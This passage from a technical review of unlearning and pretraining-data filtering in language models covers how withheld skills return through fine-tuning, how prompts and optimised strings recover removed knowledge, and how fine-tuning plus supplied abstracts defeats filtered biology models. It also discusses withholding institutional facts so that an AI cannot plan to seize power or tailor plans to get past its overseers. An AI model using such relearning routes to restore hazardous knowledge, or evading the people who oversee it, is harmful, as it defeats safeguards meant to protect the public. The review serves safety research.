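Among the legal replies, these models ranked the player's actual move first in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models and 29% for a random choice. Their rankings also depended on the position. The researchers compared the same two moves on pairs of boards, where one move answered the check only on the first board and the other only on the second. The smallest model preferred the legal move on both boards in 65% of pairs and the largest in 78%, compared with 93% to 97% for fully trained models. A model that ignored the board would score zero.

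This ranking leaves out illegal moves, which the models were much worse at avoiding. They put 45% to 52% of their probability on legal moves, compared with 85% to 91% for fully trained models. A model with 64 million weights that had read checks only as context could tell good replies to a check from poor ones, but it had not learned that it had to get out of check. It put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check.

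When the researchers returned the targets to this model, eight training steps, totaling about a million tokens, cut the probability of moves that ignore the check from 48% to 14%. Most of the lost probability went to legal king moves. The ranking among legal replies stayed the same, so the returned targets supplied the missing rule, and the rest came from what the model had already learned.

The model still needed examples of the right kind. A player can block some checks by placing a piece between the attacker and the king, but a knight's check can't be blocked. Training on 3,072 replies to knight checks raised the probability of a legal move from 57% to 90% at other knight checks. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability fell from 39% to 35%. In unlearned models, by contrast, training on one set of facts often restores others.

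### The control with scrambled answers

A well-trained model might learn any new rule quickly, even if it had not already picked up part of it. To test this, Marosi and Antal made a false rule by applying one fixed relabelling of the moves to every reply to check, so that a given correct move always became the same incorrect move. The false rule is as regular as the true one, and untrained models needed the same number of tokens to learn either, to within 6%.

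Models trained without the check targets needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the true one, so their head start was specific to the real skill.

The same control gives a rough estimate of how much of the reduction in training tokens came from general competence at chess. Late in its training, a model with 9.7 million weights learned the true rule from 0.8% of the tokens that an untrained model needed. It needed 12.7 times as many to learn the scrambled rule, or about 10% of the untrained model's total. By this calculation, general competence cut the tokens needed by a factor of about ten, and partial knowledge of the true rule cut them by a further factor of nearly thirteen.

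### Why the cost falls as models improve

A model needs far fewer tokens to learn withheld targets later in training. When the targets were returned after 97 million tokens of training, a chess model with 64 million weights needed 10.9% of the tokens required to learn them from scratch. That share fell to 0.9% after 193 million tokens and 0.25% after 644 million. These figures exclude a short warm-up that rebuilds the optimizer's running averages and contains none of the returned targets. Including the warm-up raises the late-training figures for chess to between 3.1% and 7.5%.

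As models improved in general, they needed fewer examples to learn a withheld skill later, even as the gap between them and a fully trained model widened. Both happened because a model that follows the board better learns more from each example of a skill. A model that has seen the examples all along therefore becomes much better at the skill, while one that hasn't needs fewer of them later.

For this reason, the performance of a fully trained model with the same size and background loss best predicted what share of the from-scratch tokens a model needed to learn a withheld skill. In chess, a model trained without the targets needed about 30% when the fully trained model had only just reached the set level of 60%. When the fully trained model reached 80%, one unit of log odds higher, the share fell to about 2%. The share also fell about tenfold per unit on web pages and fourfold for molecules.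 This accounts for both trends that Rathi and Radford found, that larger filtered models lagged further behind on medical text but needed a smaller share of their pretraining to catch up.

The filtered model's score barely predicted how much training it would need to learn the withheld skill. Among models that scored close to the minimum, ranking pairs by this score correctly identified which needed more training 53% of the time, compared with 85% when using the scores of their fully trained counterparts. One model trained on molecules gave the symbol that closes a ring of atoms a probability of 0.04%, which rose to 36% two training steps after the targets returned. A developer who finds no trace of a skill in a filtered model therefore learns little about how quickly someone could add it.

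The change that adds a skill can also be small and reusable. Marosi and Antal isolated the weight change that the returned targets had caused in a chess model, and its size was 1.5% of the overall size of the weights. When they added it to later versions from the same training run, without further training, the probability of a legal move rose to between 58% and 65%. It had no effect on a model with different starting weights. If larger models behave similarly, a patch made for one version of a filtered model might also work on later versions trained further from the same weights.

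### Country capitals in larger models

To test this on facts, the researchers withheld national capitals from two 7-billion-parameter models. Whenever a text named a country and then its capital within 128 tokens, they removed the capital from the training loss. The models could still learn something about the connection, for instance from texts that named the city before the country.

The set level was a 20% probability on the right answer among 102 possible ones. Ordinary models reached it after about 1.65 billion tokens.

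| Training before the targets returned | Acquisition cost, first run | Acquisition cost, second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion tokens | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| 2.1 billion tokens | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| 3.4 billion tokens | 1.8% | 1.1% |

Models that got the targets back earlier did not reach the level within 592 million further tokens, but even an ordinary model would barely have reached it by then.

Scrambled answers were again harder to learn. After 3.4 billion tokens of training, a model needed 12 times as many tokens to learn a false assignment of capitals to countries as to learn the true one, while a model learning from scratch needed only 1.3 times as many. The trained model had thus already partly learned which capital belongs to which country, an arbitrary link between two names like the one between an agency and its head.

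### The Rust programming language

The experiment closest to real data filtering concerned Rust, a programming language that made up 0.22% of the training text. The researchers removed 97% of the Rust text and trained a model with 7 billion weights on what remained. It predicted tokens that require knowledge of Rust with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for a model trained on unfiltered text. They then continued training the first model on unfiltered text.

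| Share of the accuracy gap closed | Ordinary text after filtering stopped | Text needed from scratch for the same accuracy | New Rust tokens (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 9.4 million tokens | 450 million tokens | 21,000 |
| Three quarters | 40 million tokens | 1.2 billion tokens | 89,000 |
| Nine tenths | 341 million tokens | 2.6 billion tokens | 760,000 |

The last column is the amount of ordinary text multiplied by Rust's 0.22% share. By this calculation, about 21,000 tokens of Rust, perhaps 2,000 lines of code, closed half the gap.

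However, the filter had already let some 259,000 Rust tokens through. Including these, the filtered model had read about 280,000 by the halfway point, or 28% of what the unfiltered model had read when it reached the same accuracy. That is a nearly fourfold reduction in Rust data, compared with almost fiftyfold if the leaked tokens are left out. Small leaks also make later learning faster. In chess, models that had kept 3% of the check targets needed only a quarter as much training after the targets were restored as models that had kept none.

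The ability to write working code took much longer to return than accuracy on single tokens. The researchers asked the models to complete 212 Rust functions and checked whether the results compiled. The filtered model succeeded 18% of the time and the unfiltered one 45%. After 126 million tokens of ordinary text, long after three quarters of the accuracy gap had closed, the filtered model's rate was only 20%. After 500 million it was 37%, close to the 41% of an unfiltered model trained further on the same text. An attacker who wants working programs would therefore need far more than 21,000 tokens.

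A check on smaller models avoided the leak. The researchers trained 12 models with 20 million to 300 million weights and removed every training document labelled as astronomy, Rust or Chinese. After the filtering stopped, 11 of the 12 closed half the accuracy gap using only 1.9% to 7.5% as many tokens on the subject as an unfiltered model had needed. Only one closed three quarters of the gap by the end of these short runs.

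### Never learned compared with unlearned

Marosi and Antal also compared chess models that had never learned to answer check with models that had learned it and then lost it. The researchers removed the skill by stopping training on the check targets, by gradient ascent, or by a method like RMU. They matched the models on background loss and counted tokens from the same starting probability of a legal move. The models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach a set level as those that had lost it.

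The reason appears to be that the other models still contained most of what they needed. When training resumed on ordinary chess without any check targets, models that had undergone gradient ascent again favoured legal moves over unsafe ones, by 81% to 91%, within 12 steps. The same measure moved by less than 3 points in models that had never learned the skill.

When only 10% of the check targets returned, 51 of the 52 models that had once had the skill reached the set level, compared with 5 of the 13 that had never learned it. Among the models that had once had the skill, half of those that reached the level were already there before the first target returned.

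The ratio varies with the skill and with how thoroughly training had removed it. It was between 4 and 11 for closing rings in molecules, but only between 0.8 and 2.7 for subject-verb agreement in English. However, neither stopping the targets nor gradient ascent had lowered subject-verb agreement to the level of a model that never learned it.

Shilov and colleagues found the same contrast for biology, and Lee and colleagues found it for Korean and for multiplication and division.

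### Comparing Rust with hazardous biology

The ease of this relearning seems hard to reconcile with the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, which resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. Marosi and Antal point out that this was only 0.055% of the tokens those models had trained on, while their own Rust model received up to 13%.

The difference in shares explains only part of the discrepancy. All 305 million tokens in the biology attack came from biology documents, whereas the ordinary text that closed half the Rust gap contained about 21,000 tokens of Rust. The biology attack therefore used more than 14,000 times as much relevant text.

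The kind of knowledge probably matters more. Rust has a small set of rules that recur throughout its code, and many resemble those of other programming languages. The biology test has about a thousand questions, and learning the answer to one may not help much with the next. The other skills Marosi and Antal studied are even narrower, so their percentages may not apply to a broad field such as virology.

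The Rust experiment also differs from an ordinary attack because it used continued pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues instead fine-tuned finished models, with a learning rate about one thirteenth as high. At a lower rate, a model learns less from each token, although an attacker could raise the rate.

The 7-billion-weight models had trained on less than 4 billion tokens, or about half a token per weight, compared with about 80 per weight for O'Brien's models. If the trend in chess continues, models trained for longer would need even less fine-tuning to learn withheld skills. But Marosi and Antal cite Springer and colleagues' finding that longer pretraining can lower the quality a model reaches after a fixed amount of fine-tuning.

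One research group ran all of these experiments, and the Rust result at 7 billion weights comes from a single training run. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) provide some independent support in *DETER*. They filtered medicine from models' pretraining data, then fine-tuned the finished models on medical papers. A filtered model with 1 billion weights needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. A filtered model one ninth the size, with about one ninth as much pretraining, needed 130,000. Part of the improvement may be adjustment to the style of medical papers, because the unfiltered model had trained on web pages and was not fine-tuned on medical papers.

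Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to slow this later learning. After every 50 steps of pretraining on filtered text, they inserted one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. Their smallest model then needed three times as many tokens to catch up, and the largest needed twenty times as many, with little harm to its general ability. Even so, the largest model caught up after 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of its pretraining.

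## Supplying removed knowledge in the prompt

Fine-tuning requires access to a model's weights or to a training service, but anyone who can use a model can write a prompt. A prompt can also require much less text. O'Brien's group fine-tuned filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology text, while supplying a single fact in a prompt may take one sentence.

### Three effects of a prompt

A prompt can cue knowledge that is still in the weights, supply knowledge that is missing, or teach a pattern by example. All three can raise a model's score, but a higher score shows that unlearning left the knowledge in place only if the prompt acted as a cue.

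Suppose a developer makes one model unlearn who heads each of 200 agencies, while a second model never learned the names. Researchers ask both models the same four-choice questions and put different text in front of them. In this invented example, the scores are:

| Text added to the question | Unlearned model | Model that never learned the names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 25% |
| A description of each agency's work, with no names | 70% | 26% |
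| Sixteen solved questions about other agencies | 34% | 33% |
| The agencies' staff lists | 98% | 98% |

The description contains no answers and helps only the model that stores the names, so it works as a cue. The solved questions contain no answers either, but they help both models equally, perhaps because they show that the correct option is often the longest. The staff lists contain the answers, and both models can read them.

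Without the second model, researchers could mistake any of these gains for recovered knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) finds that the field still has no standard test for reliably distinguishing suppressed knowledge from forgotten knowledge.

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy rose on questions about other invented authors, whom it had never encountered. The questions must therefore share patterns that help a model guess, and solved examples in a prompt could reveal the same patterns.

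O'Brien and colleagues attacked their biology models by putting 16 solved questions in the prompt. The filtered models resisted the attack better than the unfiltered model but worse than the models with circuit breaking. The filtered models resisted it best when the test did not show the answer options together, which suggests that the examples mainly taught test-taking. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it resist the attack on multiple-choice questions too.

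### Prompts that cue stored knowledge

An early test of cueing used "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama 2 7B that two researchers had fine-tuned in 2023 to forget the novels. Their method replaced details from the books with generic ones in the training text. They had GPT-4 grade how familiar the model seemed with the books when it continued a passage, and the model scored 77% lower than the original.

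Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, put either the first few lines of the first Harry Potter book or a summary of the series in the context. Both raised the unlearned model's familiarity score and narrowed its gap with the original model. The researchers tried to keep the answers out of the summaries, but even the short one names Hermione Granger, Ron Weasley, Lord Voldemort and Hogwarts. Unless the grader discounted those names, the model could have gained points by repeating them, so the test may have mixed cueing knowledge the model still had with supplying knowledge it lacked.

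The same researchers' trivia test is more convincing because it needed no summary. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions about the books. Unlearning had taught it to avoid the books' vocabulary when continuing a story, but it could still answer questions about them.

The most recent study of this kind is *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). The researchers, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, taught a Llama model with 3 billion weights about every author in TOFU. They then made it unlearn two of them, using NPO, SimNPO, RMU or AltPO, which also trains the model to give plausible alternative answers.

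A second model wrote prompts in eight styles for 40 questions about the two authors. Some used role play or claims of authority, and others reworded the question or asked the model to complete a text. When a prompt failed, the second model rewrote it and tried again. A third model scored from 0 to 1 how much of the correct answer each response revealed, and the researchers counted anything above 0.2 as a leak.

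| | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a model that never learned the authors (higher is better) | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.919 | 0.765 |
| Leaks, average of all eight styles | 72.8% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Leaks, multiple-choice prompts | 47.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 70.0% |

The model leaked 87.5% of the time without unlearning, so unlearning achieved little by this measure. But SimNPO appeared to have worked almost perfectly when judged by forget quality, a standard TOFU measure shown in the first row.

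Some responses clearly came from stored knowledge. One model reproduced a whole sentence, which nobody could have guessed from the question, about how a novelist's artist father and sociologist mother had shaped his writing.

However, the percentages probably overstate how much knowledge survived, because some correct answers may be guesses. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly says Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from his surname. The reported leak rates include no comparison with a model that never learned about the authors. Measuring forget quality already requires such a model, and running the same prompts on it would show how many "leaks" are guesses.

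The judge also made mistakes. In a check of ten responses, a human reader agreed with it on seven. One response gave an author's parents the wrong occupations and still scored 0.739. All three of the checked responses from the RMU model scored within 0.015 of the threshold, so a slightly different threshold could change RMU's leak rate considerably. Ten responses are too few to correct the overall figures.

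It is also unclear how much the clever prompting contributed. The plainest style, which did little more than ask for a full factual answer, produced leaks 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, more than the average for three of the four methods. Part of the gap between forget quality and the judge's results may come from how each measures forgetting, since forget quality compares the probabilities that models assign to right and wrong answers, while the judge assesses what a model writes.

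Gupta and colleagues found a far lower leak rate, 2.95%, when they translated the original questions into seven other languages. But they measured these leaks differently, by counting the words a response shares with the reference answer. If the reference answers were in English, this measure would miss correct answers in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, the three languages with no leaks. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that translation fails to recover the knowledge.

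### Prompts that a program writes

In a stronger attack, a program searches for the prompt by changing a string of tokens step by step until placing it before a question makes the model more likely to answer. The final string usually looks like gibberish. Łucki's group used 100-token strings to raise an RMU model's score on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%.

Feng and colleagues argue that such a string might supply answers instead of cueing them. The model has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so 100 tokens can carry

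$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}.$$

Choosing among four options takes 2 bits, so specifying the answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions would take roughly 1,430 bits, which fits in the string. Fewer bits are actually needed, because a model that guesses already gets a quarter of the questions right.

This calculation shows only that the string has enough room. To test the idea, the researchers trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised the answers. They used seven of the questions to optimise a string on that model, then gave the string to the original model, which had not received this training. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

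The string might have carried answers from one model to the other, or it might have made the original model better at choosing a letter. A separate result supports the second explanation. With an optimised string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when it chose letters but 26.3% when the researchers checked its written answers. Either way, a high score after this attack does not prove that the knowledge was still in the weights. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a related attack.

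Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers limit how much information an attack can add, report that limit, and test the model in several answer formats. A short cue in ordinary language meets the first recommendation better than an optimised string, because a reader can check whether the cue contains the answer.

### Why perfect unlearning would not be enough

Better unlearning could stop a cue from working by leaving the model nothing to recall, but it could not stop someone from supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) build an argument on this point in *UnUnlearning*. They use "ununlearning" to mean that the context gives a model knowledge it has unlearned or never had.

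They illustrate this with a model that knows about ears, eyes, tails, stripes, size and galloping. It defines a cat as something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a big striped cat, and a zebra as a big striped animal that gallops. A developer then removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still knows about cats, size and stripes, because it needs them for other animals. A user can define a tiger in one sentence in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again.

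Also removing stripes would prevent this, but it would damage what the model knows about zebras. Shumailov and colleagues see the same conflict in chemistry. A developer may want a model to help with school essays but not with explosives, yet the dangerous knowledge is partly a combination of harmless knowledge.

The argument applies to every unlearning method. Ideal unlearning would leave a model as if it had never trained on the removed material. If a definition in the prompt is enough to supply the missing knowledge to such a model, it will also be enough for a model whose unlearning was less complete.

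How well a prompt can restore removed knowledge depends on how much the user has to supply. A concept made of parts the model already knows needs only a definition. An arbitrary fact, such as the name of a port authority's head, has to appear in the context or follow from something else the model knows. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports that related knowledge left in a model can support such inferences even when the target fact seems to be gone. A broad practical skill could require far more text, and the model would have to understand all of it. The argument by Shumailov and colleagues shows that removed knowledge can return through the prompt, but they ran no experiments, so it doesn't show how well this works for each kind of knowledge.

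They propose filtering the model's inputs and outputs as well as what it learns. They expect this to be imperfect too, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context, and a user can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. Refusals can also reveal information, since a user who is refused one particular recipe can infer that it is the one worth having.

### Open-book tests of filtered models

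The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues are close to Shumailov's ideal case. For their open-book test, the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers in WMDP's forget set. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory and other people would find hard, but that anyone could answer easily after reading the abstract.

The filtered models did well when the abstracts were in the prompt. Filtering had removed the facts but not the models' ability to understand text about them, as expected from Shumailov's argument. An abstract is short, at a few hundred tokens, but it helps only with questions about that paper.

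Models with circuit breaking did much worse, even when the prompt contained the answer. Circuit breaking trains small sets of added weights at several layers to keep the model's activations unchanged on ordinary text and push them at right angles to their original direction on forbidden text. This happens whether the forbidden text comes from a training document or from a user, so the model has difficulty reading the passage in the prompt.

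The two defences therefore complement each other. Filtering keeps the knowledge out of the model, and circuit breaking makes it harder for the model to use a passage that supplies it. In the open-book test, filtered models with circuit breaking resisted giving correct answers.

None of the defences worked when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then gave them the open-book test, probably because each step defeats a different defence. Fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, even when the training text is WikiText, and the abstract then supplies what the filter left out. The filtered models' resistance to long fine-tuning on biology papers offers little protection here, because the attacker doesn't have to teach the model any biology.

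This combination is mainly a problem for models with public weights. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can either refuse to fine-tune a model or retest it after fine-tuning, but it still has to decide what to allow in the model's context.

O'Brien and colleagues also see an advantage for such companies, which could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. The model would help a vaccine researcher but give other users little information on the subject. A database is easier to update than GRAM's removable modules, but any user who already has the documents can paste them into the prompt.

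### When unlearning blocks reading

For many removed facts, it is a nuisance rather than a safeguard if the model cannot use them when they appear in the prompt. A person may want a company's model to forget their income but still expect help when they paste in their tax return. A publisher may want a model to stop reciting a book, while a reader who owns the book may want a chapter summarised.

In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) treat the loss of this ability as a defect. They applied six unlearning methods to Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, which had both learned TOFU's authors. They then asked about ten forgotten authors, with and without a passage containing the answer. With the passage, unlearning lowered Gemma's performance by between 15.5% and 100%. Qwen's performance fell by between 13.4% and 100%, except with UNDIAL, which trains the model towards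 adjusted answers instead of only penalising the original ones.

The models failed in several ways. One question was where an author grew up, and the answer in the passage was Karachi. The NPO model answered Tokyo, while the RMU model produced a string of meaningless syllables. The NPO model's answer could mislead a user more.

Peng and colleagues trace the problem to the part of the training objective that produces forgetting. NPO penalizes the correct answer, and the effect can carry over to prompts that contain the answer. RMU disturbs the model's activations, and the disturbance returns when a user supplies the forbidden text. Circuit breaking protects O'Brien's models for essentially the same reason.

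To repair this, they add a third term to the usual objective:

$$\mathcal{J}(w) = -\lambda_f L_f + \lambda_r L_r + \lambda_c C.$$

Training minimizes J, which raises the loss on the forget set, L_f, and lowers the loss on the retain set, L_r. The new term, C, is the KL divergence between the model's answer probabilities and the original model's when a forget-set question is asked with the relevant passage in the context. The three λ settings weight the terms. The model therefore learns to answer forget-set questions badly from memory while still using a supplied passage as the original model would.

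Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether each answer was correct. A human agreed with it on 97.5% of 120 answers. The table gives the share of correct answers for three methods:

| Model and method | Ordinary, no passage | Ordinary, with passage | Context-aware, no passage | Context-aware, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | 19% | 81% | 25% | 98% |
| Gemma, RMU | 0% | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 39% | 82% | 38% | 98% |
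| Qwen, NPO | 14% | 84% | 20% | 95% |
| Qwen, RMU | 0% | 5% | 1% | 97% |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 38% | 97% | 39% | 98% |

RMU improved most clearly, going from being unable to use the passages to using nearly all of them, while still recalling almost nothing without them. NPO had a drawback, as correct answers from memory rose by six points in both models. Peng and colleagues describe such changes as marginal, and they had chosen λ_c to allow this score to rise by up to six points. But the rise means about a third more correct answers from memory for Gemma and about two fifths more for Qwen.

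The repair also worked on PISTOL, a dataset of sales contracts between companies in which many facts concern the same firms. After Gemma unlearned the contracts between two companies with ordinary RMU, it could answer 25% of questions from a supplied passage. With the context-aware version, it could answer all of them. For another pair of companies, the figure rose from zero to 80%. On TOFU, longer passages and conflicting information lowered the scores, but the context-aware models still scored clearly higher than the ordinary ones.

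These tests measure recall, reading and general usefulness, but not whether preserving the ability to read a removed fact also makes the fact easier to restore by fine-tuning. That seems possible, because the new term keeps the model's processing of the fact close to the original, and the methods that best resist relearning tend to change that processing.

Context-aware unlearning is meant to produce what filtering produced in O'Brien's experiments, a model that cannot recall a fact but can use it when the prompt supplies it. This fits the usual definition of ideal unlearning, which is to match a model retrained without the forget set, because the retrained model could still use that information if given it. By that definition, circuit breaking and ordinary RMU remove too much. A developer worried about weapons may want that, but one handling a privacy request probably does not. Developers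 have to choose topic by topic, because a model cannot understand a passage for its owner and fail to understand the same passage for everyone else unless something outside the weights identifies the user.

### Whether a person could search instead

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that if a model can find harmful information with a search tool, a person usually could too, so the model adds little and retrieval is not too worrying. This is a good argument when someone wants a single fact that is easy to find and understand.

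Their open-book test cannot show how often that is the case. The model receives the right abstract and a question that anyone could answer from it, so a person with the abstract does not need the model. A model would add more by finding the relevant paper among thousands, combining several papers, or explaining a passage the person could not follow. A test of that help would compare people who have only a search engine with people who also have a filtered model.

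The reply also covers only the danger from a person who wants information, not from a system that acts on what it reads. Suppose a developer filters out all knowledge of who runs public bodies, then deploys the model as a purchasing agent with access to email. A supplier mentions in a message that Ms Okafor heads the port authority and approves its contracts. The agent can now write to her, and it doesn't matter that a person could have looked up her name. Whether the agent still has the name the next day depends on what the system stores.

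For such a system, the relevant comparison is between its abilities with and without the message. The open-book tests cover only part of this. They show that a filtered model can answer a question about a passage, but an agent would also have to recognise that Okafor's role matters to its task and use the information over many steps.

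## Economic and institutional knowledge

Most of the experiments above removed hazardous knowledge, or a harmless stand-in for it, to prevent misuse by people. Withholding economic and institutional knowledge is meant to guard against the AI system itself. A few researchers have argued for something similar, though none of the arguments below covers the whole subject.

### The case for withholding it

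Fabien Roger makes the most direct argument for removing this knowledge in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. An AI system that tried to take power from the people running it would need a plan, and planning is hard without information about what people outside the lab are doing or what countermeasures they have prepared. Roger would therefore remove most facts about the system's situation, such as the geopolitical position of the lab that built it and who runs that lab.

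Roger groups these facts with virology because they would be very hard for a system to work out from scratch. A capable system could probably rediscover other useful things, such as persuasion strategies or ways for an AI to become more powerful. Roger would remove these too, as long as developers monitor the model's written reasoning, presumably because the model would then have to rediscover them where monitoring could catch it. The argument applies only to early powerful systems, since more capable ones can rediscover more. Roger does not expect removal to contain a radically superintelligent system.

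In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant advise caution about building very capable systems that model human preferences and judgement. Their example is a system that designs a city's public transport. Its engineers test it on invented cities and like the results. The engineers' approval is decent evidence that the designs are good if the system knows nothing about human judgement, but a system that models their judgement may have found designs that suit the engineers rather than the passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors, because a faulty system is better able to manipulate people if it has a good model of human psychology.

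A related idea, called STEM AI, is to train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and to inspect its internal workings to check that it reasons about nothing else. The aim is again to avoid modelling humans. As a side effect, such a system would presumably contain little knowledge of companies or governments. It might still produce valuable inventions, but it could not manage an organization's purchasing.

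Only Roger's argument mentions an institution, the AI lab itself. The other two proposals concern humans. The audit argument extends fairly naturally to institutions, since a system that doesn't know how a budget committee makes decisions cannot tailor a bad plan to get past it. But none of these works proposes removing knowledge of economics, contract law or the workings of government in general. Whether that would be feasible depends on which part of this knowledge a developer wants to withhold.

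### General rules, stable facts and current details

Economic and institutional knowledge includes general rules about how prices or contracts work, stable facts about particular organisations, and details that change from month to month. They differ in how a model could come to know them:

| | General rules | Stable facts | Current details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Scarce goods cost more | Which body regulates banks | Who may approve a payment |
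| Does other text teach it? | Yes, almost any text about work or trade | Often for famous bodies, less for obscure ones | Rarely |
| Can a model infer it? | Usually | Sometimes, from reports of what a body does | Hardly ever |
| Would any model need to be told? | No | Only about obscure or new bodies | Yes |

Novels, news and product reviews often mention rents, wages, debts and broken promises, so a model trained on them can learn much of what an introductory economics course teaches without seeing a textbook. What Marosi and Antal call corpus support is probably high for general rules of economics, though they did not measure it in this field.

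By contrast, a model can't work out current details by reasoning about companies in general. For example, it can't infer that a Mr Lindqvist in accounts may approve payments of up to €20,000. An unfiltered model wouldn't know this either, because the rule is in an internal document and may have changed since the model was trained. Filtering public text therefore doesn't remove any knowledge of such details.

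A filter would make the most difference for facts that are arbitrary but public, such as who heads a port authority or an AI lab. An ordinary model learns many of these in pretraining, and a model that has never read them can't deduce them from general principles. Most of Roger's examples are of this kind. Such facts go out of date, so the filter's advantage shrinks whenever someone leaves a post.

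### Unlearning economics and law

The nearest direct evidence about general rules is in an appendix to the WMDP paper. Li and colleagues used CUT to remove knowledge of physics, economics or law from Zephyr-7B, and tested the results with MMLU. The economics questions covered high-school macroeconomics and microeconomics, and the law questions covered international and professional law. The forget sets came from openly licensed textbooks, from high-school to graduate level. The researchers split these into paragraphs and removed most equations and exercises. They also chose closely related subjects that the model was supposed to retain.

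| Subject removed | Accuracy on it | Related subject to keep | Accuracy on that | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8% → 22.2% | Mathematics | 34.6% → 33.5% | 58.6% → 56.6% |
| Economics | 60.2% → 29.0% | Econometrics | 45.6% → 36.8% | 58.6% → 56.1% |
| Law | 56.7% → 22.9% | Jurisprudence | 71.3% → 32.4% | 58.6% → 50.8% |

Accuracy on each removed subject fell to roughly the level of guessing. Removing physics left mathematics almost unaffected, but econometrics lost 43% of its margin over guessing when economics was removed, and jurisprudence lost 84% when law was removed. Accuracy on jurisprudence fell by 39 points, more than on the law questions that the researchers wanted to remove. MMLU has only about a hundred questions each on econometrics and jurisprudence, so the size of the econometrics drop is uncertain, but the jurisprudence drop is far too large to be chance.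 The drops in the overall average are partly intended, because the average includes the removed subjects.

Li and colleagues picked these topics because they seemed relatively separate from the rest of MMLU, so the damage to related subjects is discouraging. The materials and the method may have caused some of it. Law textbooks probably discuss jurisprudence, so the forget set probably covered some of what the model was meant to keep. Sondej and Yang's more selective method, CIR, might do less damage, but they tested it on specific facts, not a whole subject.

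The experiment also doesn't show whether the knowledge was gone. Li and colleagues tested fine-tuning only on cybersecurity, where it restored the model's performance. In Deeb and Roger's MMLU experiment, training on other unlearned subjects restored knowledge of business, so there is little reason to expect that knowledge of economics or law would be harder to recover.

### Famous institutions and obscure ones

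A model's knowledge of an organisation depends on how often the organisation appears in its training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search of the full 7.4-trillion-token training corpus of OLMo, an openly documented language model. The search looked for mentions of 5,000 randomly chosen organisations and as many people, places, artworks and products. Within each group, a few names appeared very often and most appeared rarely. An ordinary model may therefore know a great deal about a major central bank and almost nothing about a provincial savings regulator.

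Facts that appear often in training data also seem harder to unlearn. The best-controlled evidence comes from *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025), which used GPT-2 models trained from scratch on invented biographies. Questions about the more frequent biographies were harder to unlearn, and real facts in OLMo-7B showed a similar trend.

Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Unlearning*, compared popular and rare facts about cities in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored a fact's popularity by counting Wikipedia links for the two things it connects, then made the model unlearn either the most popular 5% or the rarest 5%. They did this with the original model and with a copy that they had first fine-tuned on all the facts. The table gives accuracy as judged by another language model, with the range across gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO:

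| Model and facts removed | Removed facts, before | Removed facts, after | Retained facts, before | Retained facts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rare | 58% | 35–37% | 84% | 67–75% |
| Original, popular | 92% | 79–82% | 84% | 75–82% |
| Fine-tuned, rare | 77% | 51–57% | 86% | 83–85% |
| Fine-tuned, popular | 86% | 25–28% | 86% | 56–68% |

In the original model, unlearning removed 37% to 40% of the accuracy on rare facts but only 11% to 13% of the accuracy on popular ones. Although judged accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points, the overlap in wording between the model's answers on popular facts and the reference answers rose from 0.77 to more than 0.9. Borisiuk and colleagues take this rise as evidence that unlearning improved the model's recall of popular facts, but the model more likely changed how it phrased its answers than learned anything.

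The fine-tuned model showed the reverse pattern, losing far more of the popular facts than the rare ones. It also lost many facts it was supposed to keep. This fits Deeb and Roger's suspicion that models store knowledge from fine-tuning more superficially. The original model is the closer comparison for a developer who wants to remove what a model learned about governments from ordinary web pages.

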